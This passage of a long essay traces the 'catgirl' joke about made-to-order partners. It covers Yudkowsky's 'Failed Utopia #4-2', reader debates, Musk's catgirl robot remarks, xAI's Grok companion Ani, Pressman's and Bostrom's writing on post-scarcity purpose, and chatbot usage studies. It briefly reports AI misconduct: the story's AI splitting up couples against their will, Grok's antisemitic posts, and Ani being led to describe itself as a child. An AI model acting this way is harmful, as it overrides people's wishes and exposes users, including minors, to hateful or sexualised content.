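The AI calls the women it creates for men "verthandi". Verthandi is one of the Norse fates, and Belldandy, the devoted goddess in the manga and anime *Ah! My Goddess*, has a Japanese version of her name. When Stephen asks the woman in his cell whether she is a robot, she protests, "I'm conscious, I have feelings," and adds that she was born five minutes ago. Yudkowsky joked in the comments that you can tell a verthandi is sentient because she doesn't have cat ears. The essay uses "catgirl" to mean a nonsentient being, so a verthandi isn't one.

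The essay's complaint about single-player love therefore doesn't apply to her. But she can also suffer, and the AI has given her no name, roughly generic memories and a man who has good reason to resent her. Yudkowsky asked readers to feel some sympathy for her. He imagined the verthandi as individuals with different personalities, some of whom move on after the men reject them. The AI counts only humans when determining whether it should die, so the verthandi apparently get no say, although there may be billions of them.

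One reader said he could never see a partner as a real person if he knew someone had designed her for him. Another suggested designing the match so that the partners were equally ideal for each other, which would be fairer, though neither would have chosen it. A third liked the whole arrangement and wanted only to "make verthandi into catgirls". This would spare the verthandi any suffering but bring back the essay's original objection.

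### Would you take it?

A surprising number of readers would have accepted the failed utopia. One reader, Roko, polled the others on whether they would prefer it to the living standards of 2009 forever, including old age and third-world poverty. Yudkowsky suspected contrarianism and wondered "how bad I would actually have to make a Utopia" before people stopped defending it. But he admitted he would probably press a button to swap the present for this world, because people were dying every day and the swap would allow more time to build a Friendly AI. He liked a reader's word, "mehtopia", for a future much better than the present and much worse than it could be.

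He didn't think even this much luck was likely, since "most programmers this stupid just kill you". *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the 2025 supplement, similarly argues that most AIs with slightly human-like preferences would not give people even a slightly nice future.

Others were horrified. Z. M. Davis thought the worst part was that by the time the men and women could build spaceships, they would be too happy to want each other back, and he promised the Singularity Institute twenty dollars. Four years later, someone who was evidently Davis replied to his younger self. He called the story's world a huge improvement in the Kaldor-Hicks sense, an economics term meaning that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in principle. He also accused his younger self of acting more horrified than he was.

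Readers who would accept the AI's world have the better case if the only alternative is the world of 2009, because the AI has ended ageing and lethal violence. But it could have done both, and given Stephen his new finger, without separating him from Helen or breaking up anyone else's marriage.

### What the AI leaves out

When LessWrong reposted the story in 2013, a reader named SamLL said it seemed to assume that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that men and women have no use for each other outside romance. SamLL wrote that even a five-year-old would ask "but what about my friends who are girls". Alicorn had made a similar point in the original thread, listing siblings, parents, children and friends among the people one would miss. Another commenter said that separating men and women would wreck science-fiction fandom.

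SamLL's opponents replied that the AI's blind spot was intentional. They said the story shows one of countless ways to get a Friendly AI almost right, and follows a man in shock for perhaps ten minutes. One of them, a gay man, asked how the plot was supposed to mention that "all of us homosexual males live in pleasure domes" on Titan. But the AI says it sent all the men to Mars, and its reason for separating the sexes makes no sense for gay couples. TheOtherDave worked out that if the AI has to keep people away from anyone they might fall for, each gay person would need a private planet.

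This defence only partly works. The AI claims to know people perfectly, so it should know that a man can miss his sister and that her absence would count against his happiness. The defence also doesn't excuse the catgirl essay, in which Yudkowsky predicted in his own voice that the sexes would drift apart. The story does include one non-romantic bond between the sexes, Stephen's with his daughter. The AI tells him that he has lost her as well as his wife, Helen, but he speaks only of Helen.

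## How the joke is used to mock and to question ideas of a good future

Yudkowsky wrote about catgirls as a real problem, but most people who mention them are joking. Some believers in the Singularity use the joke to make fun of themselves, and outsiders tell similar jokes to ridicule the believers. A few writers have returned to it seriously, to ask what people would want once they could have anything.

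### Believers laughing at themselves

The clearest case of self-mockery is Yudkowsky's fundraising pitch, published on 20 January 2009, which promised every donor a free catgirl. It's funny because he really was raising money for a Friendly AI. A donor who laughs admits that the cause also appeals to less noble wishes, so a critic who later brings up those wishes is only repeating the donor's own joke.

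Newer versions of the joke might appear on r/singularity, a Reddit forum with roughly 4.0 million members according to The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*. Its users often discuss full-dive virtual reality (FDVR), an abbreviation that, according to *Thoughts on FDVR*, nobody else uses. No thread that pairs FDVR with catgirls has turned up.

The closest example is a thread, probably from December 2022, in which the user TrainquilOasis1423 asked what people would do once AI had automated all the jobs. The top answer, with 31 points, no longer exists. The next, with 24, was the word "gaming" repeated three times, and its writer hoped for immersive games "created just for me" that would adjust the plot to the player's excitement and stress. A plan to travel, make music with friends and see family got 15 points. Someone else wanted to fly around in a little spaceship with an AI companion.

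About forty people answered, and only three asked for a robot or AI lover. One listed sexbots along with unlimited virtual sweets and reading manga. Another, mantaray179, planned to fall in love with an "ideal AI woman" who had "more loyalty than my dog" and would also give advice on health and finances, an answer that got 4 points. TrainquilOasis1423, who is married with two children, could see the appeal of love "without any of the messiness of real people", which is close to what Yudkowsky feared people would say. At least six others wanted more time with family or friends.

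Some answers mocked the others. One person planned to burgle the houses of people who were busy in virtual reality and draw on them. Another wanted to "be my fursona" (the animal character a furry fan adopts), which was the closest anyone came to asking for a tail. The thread is not representative like a survey, because forty enthusiasts chose to answer a stranger's question and a few dozen votes decided the ranking.

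### Outsiders' satire

Outsiders were making fun of the Singularity before Yudkowsky wrote his essay, though their jokes were mostly not about girlfriends. Know Your Meme's *The Singularity* collects several examples. The novelist Ken MacLeod called it "rapture for nerds", comparing it to the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful out of the world. On 28 December 2007 the humour site Something Awful published "The Lie of the Technological Singularity", which mocked people who hail their new robot overlords whenever they see a video of a Japanese robot, usually one failing to get down a staircase. A cartoon in the same collection calls the Singularity the nerd way of saying that "in the future, being rich and white will be even more awesome."

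The cartoon is the closest of these to the catgirl joke because it portrays believers as mistaking their own tastes for the future of humanity. SamLL made much the same criticism from inside the community, complaining that "Failed Utopia #4-2" seemed to overlook gay people and friends of the other sex.

Journalists have mocked Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, for wanting a machine to supply girlfriends. No dated piece has turned up in which an outsider makes the same joke about transhumanists as a group.

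### Elon Musk's catgirls

Musk's part in the joke began on 12 February 2018, when a Reddit user called MemeKrabs posted a fake tweet in his name announcing that "we can finally move on to genetically engineered cat girls". The post received more than 27,000 points within 48 hours, according to Know Your Meme. The fake tweet belongs to the genetic-engineering meme, whereas Musk himself has mostly talked about robots.

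One of Elon Musk's real remarks about catgirls dates from 2019, when he joked that a coming Tesla software feature would be a "crucial step towards catgirls" (Tangermann, *Elon Musk Says He Could Make “Catgirl” Sex Robots*). In October 2020 he polled his Twitter followers on whether Tesla should make robot catgirls, and both answers meant yes (Infobae, 2022).

In April 2022 Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences, asked Musk whether robots could become romantic or sexual partners. Musk said it was "probably inevitable" and added, "I did promise the internet that I'd make catgirls." He probably meant the 2020 poll. That September, Fortune (2022) reported that he imagined robots in the home as a "buddy" or a "catgirl" sex partner.

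Around 1 October 2022, just after Tesla had shown a working prototype of its humanoid robot Optimus, Musk tweeted: "Naturally, there will be a catgirl version of our Optimus robot." International Business Times (2022) reported that when the prototype was shown, he predicted that robots like Optimus would bring "a future of abundance, a future of no poverty". This is the closest Musk comes to the transhumanist joke. He promised the end of scarcity and a catgirl robot within a day or so of each other, but he doesn't seem to have connected them.

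Journalists mocked Musk's interest in catgirl robots. Tangermann apologised to readers for telling them about it and remarked that Musk evidently had time to daydream despite his busy personal schedule. Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Is Still Determined To Build Catgirl Robots* reminded readers that Tesla had first presented its robot as a person in a lycra suit.

xAI eventually released software, a set of animated companions for its chatbot, Grok. On 14 July 2025 Musk told Grok subscribers that a "cool feature just dropped", Gizmodo reported. The companions included Ani, a blonde anime girlfriend, and a foul-mouthed red panda. Daily Dot relayed the verdict that they looked "pulled straight from a teenage gamer's dream (or nightmare)". Grok had been posting antisemitic messages the week before, which didn't help the companions' reception.

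Ani isn't a catgirl in the anime sense but fits Yudkowsky's usage fairly well, as a romantic partner that presumably feels nothing. The fit is imperfect because every subscriber starts with the same Ani. *Elon Musk’s Grok releases two new ‘AI companions,’ including an anime girlfriend* (Desmarais, 2025) describes an "affection system" in which the user's choices in conversation affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart. Steppenwolf had told Yudkowsky that a well-designed catgirl could be demanding, and this system makes Ani very slightly so.

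Ani also drew more serious criticism. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, said an employee had got Ani to describe itself as a child after "minimal testing". The app stores still rated Grok as suitable for teenagers or for anyone over 12.

Events in 2025 also showed that men are not the only people who want artificial companions. Three days after Ani appeared, Musk said that a male companion called Valentine was coming. The essay *r/MyBoyfriendIsAI* (2025) describes a Reddit forum of about 15,000 people, most of them women, who discuss their relationships with chatbots. It also cites a 2016 article in *The Sun*, a British tabloid, which predicted that by 2025 women would be having more sex with robots than with men. Twitter users turned the prediction into a running joke and counted down the years.

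### "Varieties of Doom"

John David Pressman, who read Yudkowsky's Fun Theory posts as a teenager, published *Varieties of Doom* in November 2025. The long essay sorts the bad futures people fear from AI into layers. In the outermost layer, "existential ennui", machines take people's jobs and also become better friends, artists and advisers than any human, until they can satisfy every wish at least as well as another person could.

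Pressman extends Yudkowsky's worry about catgirls from love to company in general. People might end up alone in their inferiority, since nobody else would have a reason to put up with them when they could be talking to the AI. This is a strong reply to readers who said that anyone who dislikes catgirls can decline them, because someone who wants human friends needs other humans who want the same, and could be left without any if the others choose the AI.

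Pressman mentions one known answer, from the novella *Friendship Is Optimal*. Its AI has to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies, so it creates a circle of pony friends for each person who uploads their mind. These friends are full people, made to suit one person's life, so they are much closer to the verthandi than to catgirls. Pressman suspects the AI is right to create them, because people forced to stare all day at something better than themselves would resent it.

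The catgirls appear in his second layer, which is the loss of the future that rationalists had hoped for. He writes that their movement was a "radical plot to overthrow existing society" and replace it with "volcano lairs and ...", and was never about protecting the world as it exists. He also borrows Reedspacer's Lower Bound, but treats it as something people count on. If you expect the lair as a minimum and the AI in charge provides only subsistence, "you might not be dead but your dream sure is".

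This is a caricature of rationalists, and it leaves out Yudkowsky's argument against the catgirls. But it is partly true of the readers who would have accepted the failed utopia. The point about the minimum is also good, because Yudkowsky's rule is a way to decide which utopias to reject and doesn't guarantee that people will be offered one.

Pressman gets his standard for a good future from Yudkowsky too, who wants it to contain "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". A man alone with nonsentient catgirls is conscious and may be having fun, but there is no "each other". Pressman applies the standard to AIs that might replace humanity, and estimates the chance that they would have each of six traits:

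| Trait | Pressman's estimate |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There is more than one of them to care about | 90% |
| They care about each other | 99% |
| They get bored | 90% |
| They avoid wireheading | 80% |
| They keep learning | 90% |

These multiply to about 46%, which he lowers to a third to allow for traits he left out. A commenter asked whether the calculation requires the traits to be independent. It does, unless each estimate already assumes that the earlier traits are present. If the same designs tend to have all six traits, the true figure would be higher.

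Programs that predict each step from the previous ones easily get stuck repeating themselves, so a working agent needs some way to break the loop. Pressman suspects that human boredom partly serves this purpose. If so, removing it would be risky.

### "Deep Utopia"

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher from the Extropians' circle, wrote a book about the question, *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world", in which technology is fully developed and society works well enough that nothing needs human effort. Losing jobs is only the shallow part of this change. Retired people today still exercise to stay fit and study to learn, but in the solved world a drug keeps them fit and a machine can put knowledge straight into their brains. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, because leisure activities become as unnecessary as work.

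He distinguishes feeling bored from leading a boring life. In a solved world, technology could abolish the feeling, but a man engineered to find a blank wall fascinating would still lead a boring life if he spent it looking at one. Likewise, the edit to Yudkowsky's friend would stop him feeling bored, but his million years would be just as boring.

Bostrom has several answers to the problem of purpose. People in a solved world could have enormous pleasure, and experiences that offer more than pleasure, such as beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. A lair with catgirls could provide all of this.

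Bostrom's last answer, "sociocultural entanglement", is harder to reproduce in the catgirl lair because it concerns purposes that depend on other people and shared traditions. If your sister wants you to sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice won't do. A catgirl could make the same request, but nobody would be disappointed if you refused. Bostrom comes close to Yudkowsky's point about sympathy, although he starts from the loss of purpose and Yudkowsky from the loss of love.

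Readers of the Astral Codex Ten review of the book argued over whether any of this is needed. One thought that a sense of purpose is just a feeling, so engineers could give people as much of it as they liked. Another compared that to Nietzsche's "Last Man", who invents happiness by suppressing whatever in him might object. Someone else expected simulated relationships to leave people unsatisfied because they would know the relationships weren't real. In a separate exchange about people who want to rule a simulated realm, a commenter suggested that they could choose to forget it was simulated. Forgetting would presumably also remove the dissatisfaction with simulated relationships, but people who needed to forget evidently cared whether their relationships were real.

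### What people ask chatbots for

The joke's premise is that people who could have anything would ask for a made-to-order lover. Chatbots allow a rough test of this, because hundreds of millions of people can now ask them for nearly anything that text can provide.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by OpenAI staff and academic economists, drew on about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted one message from each conversation by topic. All games and role-play together made up 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection made up another 1.9%. Practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up nearly 80%.

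Excluding work messages would raise role-play's share only slightly, from 0.4% to about 0.5%, because about 73% of messages were unrelated to work by the end of the period. But people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 0.4% of that is 72 million.

Anthropic also used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in a 2025 study, and found something similar. About 2.9% were emotional or personal, and less than 0.5% were companionship or role-play. Both companies were describing their own products, which they may prefer the public to think of as tools. Anthropic also trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, which lowers the second figure.

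The essay on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI cites a very different result, an MIT study that found erotic role-play to be the second most popular use of ChatGPT. This ranking probably comes from an analysis of WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from a website that offered free ChatGPT access without an account to people who agreed to share their chats. Anonymous access is likely to attract people who don't want such conversations linked to their names. OpenAI's sample is much better evidence about ordinary ChatGPT users, though romantic stories may have been counted as writing. Neither collection covers companionship apps, where the share must be far higher.

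These numbers suggest that most people use chatbots for help with tasks like writing emails, but they don't measure what those people would choose after the Singularity. Today's companions are mostly text or a cartoon on a phone, so someone who ignores Ani might feel differently about a partner with a body and a perfect sense of humour. DanArmak predicted that nearly everyone would choose such a partner once the technology was finished, and 0.4% of messages to a writing assistant is weak evidence against that.

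Heavy use of companion apps wouldn't prove the joke right either. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika and found them lonelier than students usually are. A lonely person who talks to an app every evening may prefer it to silence but still prefer a friend. A subscription also costs less than therapy, travel or a flat in the city where one's friends live, so choosing an app doesn't show what people would choose if everything were free.

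In a plan posted to r/singularity, mantaray179 described an ideal AI woman who would be a lover, but also a doctor, a financial adviser and somebody to talk to about philosophy. After the Singularity there would be other ways to get most of these, so it is impossible to say how much of the wish would be left.

Pressman suggests studying video games instead, because people play them for hours without expecting money, mates or status, and often give up all three to keep playing. He thinks games appeal to the pleasure of getting better at something. That would fit the r/singularity thread, where "gaming" got 24 points and the ideal woman got 4. But gamers also have jobs and lonely evenings, and they may play because games are the cheapest pleasure they have. People born rich may be a better comparison. A reader of the Astral Codex Ten review thought that most of them live in ease and luxury,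 but that a few take doctorates in mathematics or train for the Olympics. Even they could not order a catgirl, however, and they have had only one lifetime in which to get bored.
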